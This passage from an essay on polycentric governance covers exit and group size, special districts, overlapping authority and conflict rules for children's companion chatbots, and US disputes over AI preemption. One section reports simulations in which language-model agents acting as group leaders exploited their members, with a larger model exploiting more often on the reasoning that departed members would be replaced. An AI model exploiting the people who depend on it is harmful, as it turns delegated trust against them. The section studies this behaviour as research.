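Easy exit does not guarantee good treatment either, because losing one member may barely affect a large organisation. In *The Delegation Dilemma*, Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) use a mathematical model to find how large a group can grow before the threat of one departure stops restraining its leader.

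In the model, each person either works alone or joins a group and lets its leader, the centre, make decisions for them. Several centres may offer the same service to the same population, like two rival school jurisdictions in one town. The model is therefore relevant to people switching between centres that do the same job. It does not compare separate self-governing communities with a system of overlapping authorities, because it includes only one function and nobody belongs to more than one centre.

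| Symbol | Meaning | Value used |
|---|---|---|
| *m* | Number of people in a group, including its centre | |
| *κ* | Cost of running a group for one round, which its members share equally | 1 |
| *ℓ* | What a member loses each round by giving up control | 0.6 |
| *d* | What a centre takes each round from a member it exploits | 0.4 |
| *δ* | Chance that the arrangement continues after each round | 0.99 |
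| *L* | Number of rounds before members get a chance to leave | 5 |
| *α* | Chance that an exploited member then notices and leaves | 1 |

Someone who works alone bears the whole cost, *κ* = 1. Each member of a group of *m* bears a share, *κ*/*m*, and also loses *ℓ* = 0.6. The total is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 for each member of a group of two, which is worse than working alone. It is 0.33 + 0.6 = 0.93 in a group of three, which is slightly better, so a group is worth joining only if it has at least three members.

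The upper limit comes from the centre's side. When one member leaves, the centre's own share of the cost rises from *κ*/*m* to *κ*/(*m* − 1), a difference of

*κ* / [*m*(*m* − 1)]

In each round, keeping one member is worth 0.167 to the centre in a group of three, 0.024 in a group of seven, and about 0.001 in a group of thirty. Members of a larger group gain by sharing the cost with more people, but for the same reason each of them is worth less to the centre.

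A centre that exploits one member collects *d* in each of the *L* rounds before the member can go. After that, with probability *α*, the member leaves for good and the centre pays a larger share of the cost in every later round. Future rounds count for less because the arrangement may end first. Adding up all the rounds on this basis, the centre gains *d*(1 − *δ*ᴸ)/(1 − *δ*) and expects to lose *ακδ*ᴸ/[*m*(*m* − 1)(1 − *δ*)]. It has no reason to exploit anyone if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which is true when

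*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ *ακδ*ᴸ / [*d*(1 − *δ*ᴸ)]

With the values in the table, the centre gains 1.96 in total from exploiting one member. Its expected loss is 2.26 in a group of seven and 1.70 in a group of eight, so seven is the largest group size at which the centre will not exploit a member. Thirty people would need at least five groups (30/7, rounded up) and could form at most ten groups of three.

The result depends heavily on how long members must wait before they can leave.

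| Rounds before members can leave | Largest group whose centre will behave | Number of such groups for 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2 to 10 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 to 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 to 10 |
| 20 | 3 | 10 |

If members had to wait 40 rounds, the largest safe group would shrink to two people, and no group would be both safe and worth joining. The largest safe group would also shrink, to four people, if exploited members noticed and left only a quarter of the time, even with a wait of five rounds.

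A family on an island is like a member whose exit is slow and unreliable, because it may have to sell a house or finish a school year before leaving, and may decide to put up with bad treatment instead. By the model's reasoning, an island that relied on exit alone would have to be very small to be safe, which would make it hard to run its own schools, courts and hospitals. But this limit assumes that members leave one at a time. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note that mass departures, reputation, audits and legal penalties could keep larger groups honest. They also cite an experiment with Chilean fishers, who often formed one large group when monitoring was cheap and many small ones when they had no monitoring.

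### Thirty agents and their leaders

The formula also assumes that members who leave are not replaced. To see what happens when they can be, the researchers ran ten simulations of the game, each with 30 copies of the language model GPT-6 Luna instructed to maximise their own payoffs. In five simulations, one agent started as the centre of a group containing everyone. In the other five, all the agents started alone. Each simulation ran for 20 periods of five rounds, and agents could change groups between periods. Exploited members always left at the end of the period, so exit was as reliable as it could be.

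The agents repeatedly formed several groups, and in 117 of the 200 periods at least two groups had between three and seven members. But agents moved to larger groups because the shared cost was lower there, and some groups reached 14 members. Centres then exploited their members, the members left, and new groups formed. After the first period, members were exploited 52.9 per cent of the time in the simulations that began with one large group, and 42.2 per cent of the time in the others.

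Sharing costs made the agents better off overall than working alone, but centres took almost all of the gain. They took 91.9 per cent of it in the simulations that began with everyone alone and 104.4 per cent in those that began with one large group, so ordinary members in the second kind ended up worse off than if they had never joined. Members did worse when authority started in one place, which gives some support to a polycentric design, but with only five simulations of each kind the difference is suggestive at most.

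A centre that lost members could expect to replace them, which helps explain why exit protected people so poorly. Agents that left a group could often rejoin it later, and other agents were looking for a group with low costs. The researchers gave 1,988 of Luna's decisions about exploitation to a larger model, GPT-6 Sol. Sol started new exploitation in 41.8 per cent of them and Luna in 31.8 per cent. Where Sol chose to exploit and Luna did not, Sol mostly wrote that other members would soon fill the gap, while Luna wrote mainly about the higher costs that departures would bring. These explanations do not prove what caused the decisions.

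People do not always maximise their own payoffs as the simulated agents were instructed to, so we can infer little about human communities from the exact percentages. The replacement problem is more general. Departing families put little pressure on a prosperous island with a queue of applicants, and the same is true of a popular church or school. The problem was also worse in the simulations than it need be in life, because agents could see how large each group was but not how its centre had treated other members, so newcomers could not avoid a centre with a bad record. Requiring every body to publish complaints and departures would make exit more effective without making anyone move.

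The agents also had no vote, so a centre kept its position for as long as it wanted to and still had members. In experiments on human groups by John Hamman, Roberto Weber and Jonathan Woon, people willingly handed decisions about a shared fund to someone they had elected, and could replace representatives who did badly. An order that relies on exit alone, such as Kukathas's archipelago, lacks that protection.

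### Many small elections

The United States has more than 39,000 special districts, according to *Special-Purpose Governments* (Clarke and Hansmann, 2025). These districts show how voice works when there are many single-issue bodies. Few people vote in their elections. Berry, like Clarke and Hansmann, relies on a 1994 study by Nancy Burns, who called a turnout of 2 to 5 per cent unusually high. Burns also found that some officials did not know when their district's next election was, or whether there would be one.

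Low turnout matters more because, Berry argues, the people who vote differ from those who stay at home. Districts usually hold their elections at different times from national ones, and the people who vote tend to have the most at stake. In California, for example, Terry Moe found that members of teachers' unions were two to seven times more likely than other registered voters to vote in school district elections.

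This can raise taxes. Suppose a town of 1,000 households has a parks district, and 20 households want new tennis courts worth $300 a year to each of them. The courts would cost $10,000 a year, or $10 per household, so the town as a whole would lose $4,000 a year. If only 30 households vote, including those 20, the proposal passes by 20 votes to 10. The other 970 households could have stopped it, but each would have saved only $10 a year, which may not be worth an evening learning about the parks district.

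Now suppose the town has ten districts, each with its own 20 enthusiasts and a similar project. Every household pays $100 a year for projects that are worth less than they cost. If a single council decided all ten, the whole $100 would be at stake in one election, and the 800 households with no favourite project would have a much stronger reason to vote. Berry compares the tax base to a common-pool resource, because each district takes from it without counting the effect of its taxes on the others. He develops the theory further in *Imperfect Union* (2009), whose central idea is that moving an issue from a general government to a single-function district gives the interest groups concerned more influence over it.

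To test this, Berry compared 2,910 American counties in 2002. He measured the number of overlapping taxing bodies per municipality and how much all local governments together raised per resident. Going from one overlapping body per municipality to four was associated with an extra $137 to $402 per resident, depending on the method. The typical county raised $1,486 per resident, so the increase was roughly 10 to 25 per cent.

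Residents of counties with more districts might want more public services, so Berry tested several other explanations. Counties with more overlap did not provide a wider range of services, and they spent more even on the services that nearly every county provides. The extra money did not go to construction, which special districts often exist to finance. The number of districts mostly reflected old state laws that made them easy or hard to create, and it had changed little since 1972, so a recent demand for spending is less likely to have produced them. These tests do not rule out every other difference between counties, but they make Berry's explanation the most plausible of those he considered.

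Higher taxes are not necessarily bad. Berry points out that governments competing for businesses and residents may keep taxes too low, in which case overlap could bring taxes closer to what people want. Residents may also get better services for their money. *A Spatial Theory of Overlapping Local Governments* (Ruggieri 2024), however, finds that households end up worse off in a model where local taxes lower house prices. When one district raises its tax, houses lose value, and every other district that taxes those houses loses revenue. Because people outside the district bear part of the cost, its voters choose more spending than they would if they bore the full cost.

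Ruggieri's explanation works only if the districts have different boundaries. Berry found that districts with the same boundaries as a city or county were associated with at least as large an increase in revenue as districts with different boundaries, though he lacked boundary data for more than a third of special districts. This fits Berry's account, which attributes the problem to who votes. If he is right, getting more people to vote would help much more than redrawing boundaries.

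### Whether fewer bodies would cost less

A more direct test comes from California, which in 2000 gave a commission in each county stronger powers to review, merge and dissolve local bodies. St.Clair (2026), in *The Fiscal Consequences of Special District Consolidation*, compared California with a weighted mix of other states, mainly Texas and Illinois, that had followed a similar path before the reform. California ended up with 15 per cent fewer special districts than it would otherwise have had. Local spending per person did not fall, and the governments that remained spent more than similar ones elsewhere.

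This seriously challenges anyone who expects mergers to save money, but it weakens Berry's theory less than it seems to. On Berry's own figures, 15 per cent fewer overlapping bodies would lower an average county's revenue by only about 1 to 3 per cent. St.Clair's yearly estimates for spending should have been close to zero before the reform, but in some of those years they were off by as much as 10 per cent, so the study could easily have missed an effect that small. The commissions also had no clear effect on the administrative districts, where St.Clair thought savings most likely, and mainly slowed the creation of new districts.

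Clarke and Hansmann raise a different objection, that low turnout can be harmless. In an irrigation district where every member is a farmer who wants cheap water, and votes and charges both depend on acreage, almost any group of voters would choose much the same policy, so most farmers can sensibly stay at home. Turnout is also not always low. In a survey of Minnesota's special districts, 47 per cent of respondents reported turnout between 50 and 75 per cent in a presidential election year. These figures are self-reported, but they suggest that the date of an election makes a large difference to turnout.

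The argument about farmers works for water because everyone wants the same thing. When members of a school district disagree about whether to allow AI in classrooms, the decision can depend on which parents vote. If opinion in a district of 100,000 voters is evenly split and 4,000 people vote, a group that can bring 500 extra supporters to the polls will usually win, so software companies, teachers' unions and campaigning parents all have reason to try.

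Voluntary membership could recreate the farmers' situation. Frey's scheme would allow two school jurisdictions with opposite AI policies to share a town, and the members of each would already agree on the main question. Low turnout would then do less harm, and anyone who lost a vote could switch. Most American special districts lack this safeguard, because their members disagree, cannot easily leave, and seldom notice the elections. Their record is therefore evidence about territorial single-issue bodies, but much weaker evidence about those that people choose to join.

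### Who gets a vote

Some single-purpose bodies do not give all their residents a vote. In 1973 the US Supreme Court allowed a California water storage district to restrict voting to landowners, reasoning that it had limited powers and its costs fell on their land. Apart from school districts, Clarke and Hansmann know of no single-purpose district where courts have applied the one person, one vote rule.

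An Arizona district began by supplying water to farms, and its landowners elected its managers, with more votes for more acres. It later started selling electricity, and eventually supplied nearly half the people in the state, including much of Phoenix. By then 98 per cent of its income came from electricity, and the profits helped to pay for the farmers' water. People who bought the electricity had no vote unless they owned enough land. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld these voting rules by five votes to four.

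Single-issue bodies tend to take on new tasks, and as this case shows, the electorate may not change to match. Clarke and Hansmann doubt that any workable voting rule could have been fair to both groups. With one vote per person, city residents could instead have made the farmers pay for the residents' electricity. Clarke and Hansmann would have split the district in two. They argue that a government makes decisions most easily when it has either one task or a great many. Members tend to agree about a single task, and when there are many, no single interest dominates and voters judge the government on whether it is honest and competent. With two or three tasks, one group can take control and charge the others.

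An advocate of the archipelago can use half of this argument, because an island government decides so many things that no faction can easily capture it by voting on one of them. But nearly everyone wants honesty and competence, so an election fought over them settles few value questions. An island's founders would have to rely on people agreeing about values before they arrived, and the surveys of public opinion suggest that most people agree with any ready-made set of answers only in part. The idea of an archipelago also doesn't require islands to hold elections, and a religious community might leave every decision to its clergy.

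### Following a dozen bodies or one

Christopher Goodman, who teaches public administration, asks students who own homes to bring their property tax bills to class. They recognise the county, the city and the schools, but the bills also list bodies such as mosquito abatement districts and joint water authorities (Goodman 2021, *Special Districts*). Dozens of local officials commonly represent each citizen, and in some places hundreds do (Berry, *Imperfect Union*), whereas a member of a community in an archipelago has only one government to watch.

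Following several bodies takes less extra work than their number might lead one to expect, because the number of questions is the same. Someone who wants to follow schools, water and policing has to learn about all three whether one council or three boards decide them. But each additional body adds the work of finding out who sits on it, when it meets and when it holds elections. If that takes four hours a year for each body, a dozen bodies take 48 hours, which most people will not spend. A general-purpose government is also more likely to attract newspapers and opposition parties that do part of this work for everyone.

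On the other hand, a vote for a single government covers everything it does, as a vote for New York's mayor does, so officials can't tell from it which policies the voter disliked. With separate bodies, most people would follow only the two or three they care about most. That can work well, since a parent is more likely than a pensioner to know what a school's AI policy does. It works badly when the people who care most want something that harms the rest, as in the tennis courts example.

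Several changes could make it easier for citizens to monitor many authorities. Holding all the elections on one day would spare people from keeping track of a dozen election dates, and the Minnesota survey suggests that many more would vote. Berry thinks strong political parties can help by informally coordinating the policies of overlapping governments. Voters can then rely on party labels instead of studying every candidate, but this brings back some of the bundling that separate bodies were supposed to end, because a party offers one set of positions for all of them. AI agents that follow meetings and report to their users might also make monitoring easier, if people could trust them.

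Someone also has to add up what the separate bodies tax and borrow. Greer, Moldogaziev and Scott (2018), in *Polycentric governance and the impact of special districts on fiscal common pools*, studied Georgia counties from 2005 to 2014 and found that special districts significantly affected each county's total debt relative to its resources. They question fiscal policies that ignore some of the bodies drawing on the same tax base. A wider authority could publish the total for each household or cap it. Berry's results hint that caps work, since overlap seemed to raise revenue less in states with strict property tax limits, though the difference was not statistically significant.

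Rules may accumulate in the same way as taxes, because each body gets the credit for its own rule and bears little of the burden, though no study of special districts has tested this. Suppose a school board, an examining body and a child-protection agency each require parents to approve a pupil's use of AI. Each form takes ten minutes and seems reasonable to the officials who designed it, but none of them has to fill in all three. On an island, one government would issue all the forms and receive all the complaints.

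Children cannot leave an island in the archipelago by themselves, and they have no more power over a single-issue body. A 14-year-old who uses a companion chatbot cannot resign from a child-protection body or vote for its board, and the parents who could act for the child may be the reason the child needs protection. Such a child depends on a second authority that can overrule the child-protection body.

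## Settling conflicts between overlapping authorities

A second authority can protect a child from the first only if people know whose decision prevails when the two disagree. Assigning each question to a suitable body makes such conflicts rarer but cannot prevent them all, so a polycentric order still has to choose a rule for settling them.

### Six rules for one chatbot

If a 15-year-old wants to use a chatbot that behaves like a romantic partner, at least six authorities could have a rule about it. The parents may forbid it. The school controls its own devices. The platform that offers the chatbot sets a minimum age, and the developer of the underlying model may limit how platforms use it. The state and the national government may each pass a law.

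In the United States, several of these bodies are acting at once. On 28 October 2026 New York's governor signed a law against "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18, which takes effect on 1 January. It outlaws any suggestion to a child that the chatbot is a real person with emotions or has an actual relationship with the child (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). It also covers flattery, sexually explicit material and messages that encourage secrecy. In September California chose a different method, a law that requires developers to assess the risks their models pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit.

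Two Senate bills differ on how much say parents should have over their children's use of AI chatbots. The GUARD Act would take the decision away from parents by banning AI companions for minors nationwide. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), an announcement from Hawley's office. The other bill, described by The Daily Signal, would help parents make the decision themselves by requiring companies to offer family accounts, which would let them read their children's chat logs and set time limits.

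Many conflicts between such rules can be settled without a judge. If the state forbids a romantic chatbot and the parents allow it, the company can comply with both by not offering it. Each body can punish breaches of its own rule regardless of the others, so where there is no agreed way to settle conflicts, the strictest rule usually prevails by default. That rule can also affect people it was not written for. The digital-rights group EFF warns that the GUARD Act's fines of up to $250,000 per violation could lead companies, particularly small ones, to block younger users altogether or drop conversational features.

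In other conflicts, a company cannot obey every authority. If a federal law required it to keep logs of children's conversations for parents to read, and a state law forbade it to store them, the company would have to break one of the laws or leave the state. Being cautious would not help, and someone would have to decide which law applied.

### Five ways to decide

Suppose the parents would allow the romantic chatbot, their state forbids it, and a national law requires only that chatbots disclose that they are machines. Each of the main conflict rules can be applied to these three positions.

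| Conflict rule | Result for this family | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule prevails | Forbidden | One cautious body decides for everyone it covers |
| Most permissive rule prevails | Allowed | Parents who forbid it can lose to any body that does not |
| Highest level prevails | Allowed, with disclosure | A national majority overrides states and families |
| Smallest competent level prevails | Allowed, if the parents count as competent | People disagree about who is competent |
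| Each body decides part of the matter | Depends on which part each body gets | People disagree about where the parts divide |

A national law can also combine two of these rules. The state's ban stands if the national law is a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, but not if it is a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so.

The rule that favours the smallest competent level is called subsidiarity, and the EU treaties include a version of it. Except in areas where the EU alone has authority, it may act only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. Almost any dispute can become one about what counts as "well enough", and the EU's Court of Justice has hardly ever struck down a law on this ground. The chatbot raises the same difficulty. Parents know their child better than any official does, but they cannot see how a company has designed its product to hold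 a teenager's attention, and a few parents are themselves the danger. Parents may be competent to decide how late the child can use a chatbot but not to judge what it is doing.

### How vetoes add up

Suppose that five bodies have a say over some practice, that each would allow it with probability 0.8, and that they decide independently. If all five must agree, the practice is allowed with probability

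0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

If a single permission is enough, the probability is 1 − 0.2⁵, or about 99.97 per cent. The five bodies are equally tolerant in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the conflict rule.

| Bodies with a say | All must allow it | Any one may allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 96% |
| 3 | 51% | 99% |
| 5 | 33% | 99.97% |
| 10 | 11% | Almost 100% |

If one body allows 80 per cent of practices, five bodies with vetoes would each have to allow about 96 per cent to allow as many between them.

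The conflict rule also determines how much families can differ. The company, the state and the nation apply the same rules to every family in the state, while the rules of parents and schools vary. Under the strictest conflict rule, the chance that at least one of the three shared bodies forbids a practice is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent, so about half of all practices would be unavailable to every family, whatever parents and schools wanted. Under the most permissive rule, the chance that at least one shared body allows a practice is 1 − 0.2³, or 99 per cent, and no parent or school could then keep it out. The permissive rule would therefore leave even less room for difference, because families with strict values could exclude almost nothing. Local differences survive in full only if the smallest body decides or if the family keeps some part of the matter for itself.

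Real bodies' decisions are correlated, because they read the same news and one scandal can turn all of them against a practice in the same month. If all five always agreed, the practice would be allowed 80 per cent of the time under any rule. When each of the five has a veto, the true figure lies between 33 and 80 per cent, and is lowest where the bodies' values differ most.

This arithmetic favours the archipelago. A practice on an island needs only the island's approval, which it gets 80 per cent of the time. If the common authority also has a veto, the practice gets past both 64 per cent of the time. Polycentric governance can match that only if most of its bodies have no veto over most questions.

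Vetoes are worth their drawbacks when a wrong permission cannot be undone, as with a model that could help someone design a pathogen. If five regulators each had a veto and a 20 per cent chance of wrongly approving its release, and erred independently, the chance that none of them blocked it would be 0.2⁵, about 1 in 3,000. If they blocked a safe model, its developer could apply again the next year. A user who dislikes a blunt assistant can change it the same afternoon, so giving five regulators a veto over its tone would prevent very little harm and greatly restrict users' choice.

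### Dividing one matter between two authorities

In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), the legal theorist Ayelet Shachar developed a detailed proposal for splitting a matter between authorities. She addresses what she calls the paradox of multicultural vulnerability. When a state lets a minority community run its own family law, in order to treat the community fairly, it may leave weaker members open to unfair treatment by stronger ones. One of her examples is Julia Martinez, a member of the Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico who married outside the tribe. The tribe accepted the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did, so Martinez's children could not vote in its elections or inherit her home. In 1978 the US Supreme Court left the tribe's rule in place.

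One response is for the state to override the community. Kukathas's response is that Martinez was free to leave. Shachar objects that both make a woman choose between her rights and her culture. Her alternative is joint governance, in which the state and the community both have authority over the same person in the same matter. In the version she favours, a matter such as marriage is divided into sub-matters, and neither authority controls all of them. At fixed points, a person whom one authority has failed can take the sub-matter to the other.

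Marriage can be divided into at least two matters. Status covers who counts as married and which children belong to the community, and distribution covers who gets the property and who owes support if the marriage ends. A community could decide status while the state handles distribution, so neither could complete a divorce alone. A wife who would fare badly under the community's property rules could use the state's and remain a member in good standing. The community's leaders would also have a reason to improve their rules, since members could partially exit by using the state's rules for some matters, which is easier than leaving the community.

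Since 1983, New York has denied a civil divorce to a spouse who sues for one without first removing religious barriers to the other's remarriage. Under Jewish law, a wife cannot remarry until her husband gives her a *get*, a bill of divorce, and some husbands refuse in order to extract money. Rabbis still decide what counts as a *get*. But the state can make such a conflict worse by putting pressure on a decision that belongs to the other authority. Some rabbis objected that a *get* given under financial pressure from a court is void, especially after a second law in 1992 let courts consider these barriers when dividing property.

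Under joint governance of companion chatbots, the state might decide what the product may do, such as whether it can claim to be human or encourage secrecy. Parents would decide whether their own child uses it, for how long, and whether they read the logs. The school would govern its classrooms, and a congregation could advise its members. American lawmakers have already made some of these divisions. K-12 Dive reports that Josh Hawley, the GUARD Act's sponsor, said it would not affect schools that use chatbots for educational purposes, and that similar state laws explicitly exempt educational chatbots. The family accounts bill would override conflicting state laws but let states make their own rules to protect children under 13.

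The division works for time limits and classrooms but not for romance. New York's law bars any suggestion of an actual relationship with the child. That is a rule about design, but it also determines whether a chatbot may act as a minor's romantic partner, so parents have nothing left to decide on that point. Tutoring tools with a personality are also hard to classify, and Amelia Vance of the Public Interest Privacy Center told K-12 Dive that they fall into a "gray area". A polycentric order that splits a matter between authorities therefore still needs someone to decide which part a new case belongs to.

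Shachar's safeguard also depends on a person who can choose between authorities. An adult can take a property dispute to a state court, but a 13-year-old whose parents allow too much, or who wants help that the parents forbid, usually can't start a case and doesn't know that one is possible. Someone else, such as a teacher, a doctor or the state's attorney general, has to be able to bring the complaint. New York's law lets the attorney general do this against companies without a parent's permission.

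### What coordination costs

Overlapping jurisdictions are hard to coordinate even with a good conflict rule. Hooghe and Marks call this the coordination dilemma. When one jurisdiction's policies spill over onto others, they have to coordinate, and doing so becomes steeply harder as their number grows. They name this Scharpf's law, after the political scientist Fritz Scharpf. Two governments that deal with each other repeatedly can keep a bargain by answering each breach with one of their own. In a large group, it is harder to punish a government that breaks the bargain without also hurting those that kept it, and each government would prefer to leave the punishing to the others.

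The number of possible groups grows quickly as governing bodies are added. Five bodies can form 10 pairs and 26 groups of two or more, while twelve can form 66 pairs and 4,083 groups. Few of these groups will need to meet, but officials have to find out which ones do.

Hooghe and Marks see two ways to limit the burden of coordinating jurisdictions. One is to have few jurisdictions and let each decide many questions, as an archipelago does. The other is to have many and, following Herbert Simon, divide their tasks so that they seldom affect one another. The second approach suits companion chatbots poorly because they fall within so many bodies' tasks.

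Mark Lubell and his colleagues have studied these costs in water management, where agencies, cities, farmers and environmental groups meet in many overlapping forums. They call such a system an ecology of games, because the same organisations take part in several forums at once and what they do in one changes what is at stake in another. For a 2017 article, they surveyed participants around Tampa Bay in Florida, in the delta of California's Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers, and in the Paraná delta in Argentina. They found a link between how effective people thought a forum was and the costs of taking part in it, such as finding reliable information and reaching agreements that held. These opinions are only indirect evidence about the state of the water, and organisations that could not afford to attend were probably underrepresented.

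Unequal resources matter more as the number of forums grows. An agency with 50 staff can send someone to every meeting, while a parents' group with two volunteers has to pick one. McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, lists six ways in which real polycentric systems fall short: structural inequities, coordination failures, a bias towards small changes, excessive complexity, structural fissures, and a lack of clarity about values. He adds that citizens may struggle to work out which official to blame for a bad result. McGinnis is a former director of the research workshop that the Ostroms founded, so these criticisms come from a supporter of the concept. He still expects people in such systems to have more ways of correcting these faults than people under a single authority.

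That hope depends on the system staying polycentric. In a 2020 working paper, *When Is Polycentric Governance Sustainable?*, McGinnis, Elizabeth Baldwin and Andreas Thiel asked how such systems cause their own dysfunction. Unequal power is a likely cause. An organisation that does well in one forum can use its gains in the next, steer disputes towards the forums that favour it, and eventually help rewrite the rules that connect the forums. The centres would remain formally independent, but one interest would set the terms for all of them.

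Something similar may be happening with chatbots. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to shape state rules so that some of their key products are exempt. The conflict rule affects where this kind of lobbying works. If the strictest rule prevails, a company has to win in every state, because one strict legislature is enough to restrict it, whereas if the highest level of government prevails, it needs to win only in Congress. Companies that call for a single national rule instead of 50 different ones may have a fair complaint about costs, but they would also have only one legislature to persuade.

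### Who may regulate AI in the United States

American states and the federal government have disputed for a year who may regulate AI, and by early December 2026 neither Congress nor the Supreme Court had settled the question. Under the constitutional rule of pre-emption, a valid federal law displaces a state law that conflicts with it. But Congress has not passed a statute that displaces state AI laws, so the Trump administration has tried to restrain the states by other means.

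Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that an executive order of 11 December 2025 required the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed statement under which state laws such as Colorado's AI Act would give way wherever they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, answered that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

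Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 act, and in May 2026, before any ruling, the state replaced it with a law that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The legislature may have had other reasons for the change, but a state facing an opponent with more lawyers can give up much of a law even if no court rules against it. Minnesota instead defended its ban on technology that produces sexualised images of people. A federal judge refused xAI's request to block the ban, finding that the balance weighed heavily in the state's favour, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*.

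The bills before Congress contain nearly every conflict rule in the earlier table. In June, the House voted 267 to 117 to pass the KIDS Act, a children's online safety package that would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Its supporters call it a floor, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* notes that the GUARD Act would let states apply their own laws if these are "at least as protective" of users. A Senate draft would instead override state AI laws and give the federal government power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

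The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July, would instead divide authority between the federal government and the states. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, states could not impose new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits, or incident reporting. They would keep their general laws, their rules for people and companies that use AI, and their laws protecting minors. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the reports and help enforce the federal rules.

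| Proposal | Who prevails |
|---|---|
| KIDS Act | The state, if its rule is stricter |
| GUARD Act | The state, if its rule is at least as protective |
| Family accounts bill | The federal government, except on protecting children under 13 |
| FRONTIER Act | The federal government on three tasks, the states on most others |
| Senate draft on unsafe models | The federal government |

The FRONTIER Act's division of authority matches the reach of the risks fairly well. Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI risks "don't stop at state lines". That is a strong reason for a national rule on models that could help start an epidemic, but a much weaker one for a national rule on children's chatbots. A state can protect its own children even if the next state does nothing, and the bill leaves that subject to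 the states.

Trahan has since moved towards making the bill a floor. Her 19 November summary calls for more protective state laws to stand and weaker ones to give way. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective", and the companion chatbot laws show how hard this could be. An age limit of 18 is plainly stricter than one of 16. But New York prohibits certain features, while California makes companies assess and audit their own products. Neither approach is simply stricter, since a company could satisfy either one while breaching the other. Parents' access to chat logs is even harder to rank, because it protects a child from the company but exposes the child's private thoughts to the parents. A judge would have to make a value judgment to rank these laws.

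People can also disagree about whether a law sets a minimum standard that states can exceed. Supporters of the KIDS Act say it lets states go further, but a bipartisan group of 44 state attorneys general warned that it could limit their power to enforce stronger protections. Democrats take control of the House in January, and members there are rewriting the leading bill to protect stronger state rules, so the rule for settling conflicts may change with the election results.

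### Who has the last word

Disputes like these are a problem for some philosophers' proposals to divide authority among smaller jurisdictions so that a diverse society no longer has to agree on everything. *Still Thin but Thicker than Thin* (Limbaugh 2021) argues that the three most developed models of this kind wrongly assume that the jurisdictions will not disagree with one another. Diverse jurisdictions will disagree, and settling their disputes requires the general agreement that the models were supposed to make unnecessary. For example, a permissive state may host a chatbot company whose users include children in a strict state. Anyone judging between the two states needs a standard for what children may do online, but the states are separate jurisdictions partly because their standards differ.

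Limbaugh calls these models polycentric, but her description also fits an archipelago, so her objection applies to both. She proposes a way to adjudicate disputes without recreating the original problem each time. Judging by the title, jurisdictions would share a little more than a bare minimum but remain free to disagree about most values.

People who cannot agree about chatbots may still accept a shared procedure for settling disputes, such as a court, because when they set it up they do not know which cases they will lose. The groundwater pumpers of Los Angeles distrusted one another but accepted a court's judgment and an official to supervise it. A shared procedure lasts only while the losers expect to win sometimes. A religious minority that loses every case about its children's schooling and software has little reason to keep accepting the court, even if the procedure looked fair at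 the start.

An objection going back to Hobbes is that a final arbiter turns a polycentric order back into a single-centred one, because whoever decides which authority prevails can decide every question in favour of itself or its friends. Hooghe and Marks observe that a single court system with ultimate authority holds most systems of nested general-purpose governments together. The economist Roland Vaubel argued in a 2009 article that constitutional courts tend to promote centralisation, and a national court has some reason to favour its own level of government.

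A court is still a limited centre. It cannot take up a question until someone brings a case, it does not draft chatbot laws, and it relies on other bodies for money and enforcement. Legislatures can respond to its rulings by changing the statute or, with much more effort, the constitution. If the court decides only who has authority over companion chatbots, parents, schools and states still decide what is allowed. The court comes closer to being a single centre when its test for which authority prevails depends on the value in dispute, as a "more protective" test does. A conflict rule based on facts people can check, such as the user's age, the company's location or who owns the device, leaves the court much less to decide.

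Overlapping authorities can also operate without a final arbiter. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court and the EU's Court of Justice have each claimed final authority on some questions for half a century. In 1974 the German court reserved the power to test European law against the basic rights in the German constitution. In 1986 it agreed not to use that power as long as the European court protected such rights well enough, which gave the European judges a good reason to protect them. This arrangement broke down in 2020, when the German court rejected a European ruling on bond purchases by the European Central Bank. The European Commission started legal action against Germany in 2021 and dropped it within months, after the German government assured it that Germany accepted the authority of EU law.

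This arrangement supports Vincent Ostrom's view that centres able to block one another can do without a sovereign. It works between courts that want to avoid a showdown. Poland's constitutional tribunal made a similar claim against European law in 2021, when the Polish government was weakening judicial independence, and the lack of a final arbiter helped that government remove checks on its own power. A company releasing a chatbot next month would also be worse off with conflicting final rulings from two courts than with a mediocre ruling from one.

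An archipelago avoids many of these conflicts, because an island's school and its child-protection office answer to the same government and so cannot stay in conflict for long. If the only other authority is a common one above the island, there is one boundary to dispute, compared with ten between five overlapping bodies. This helps families who mainly want a clear answer.

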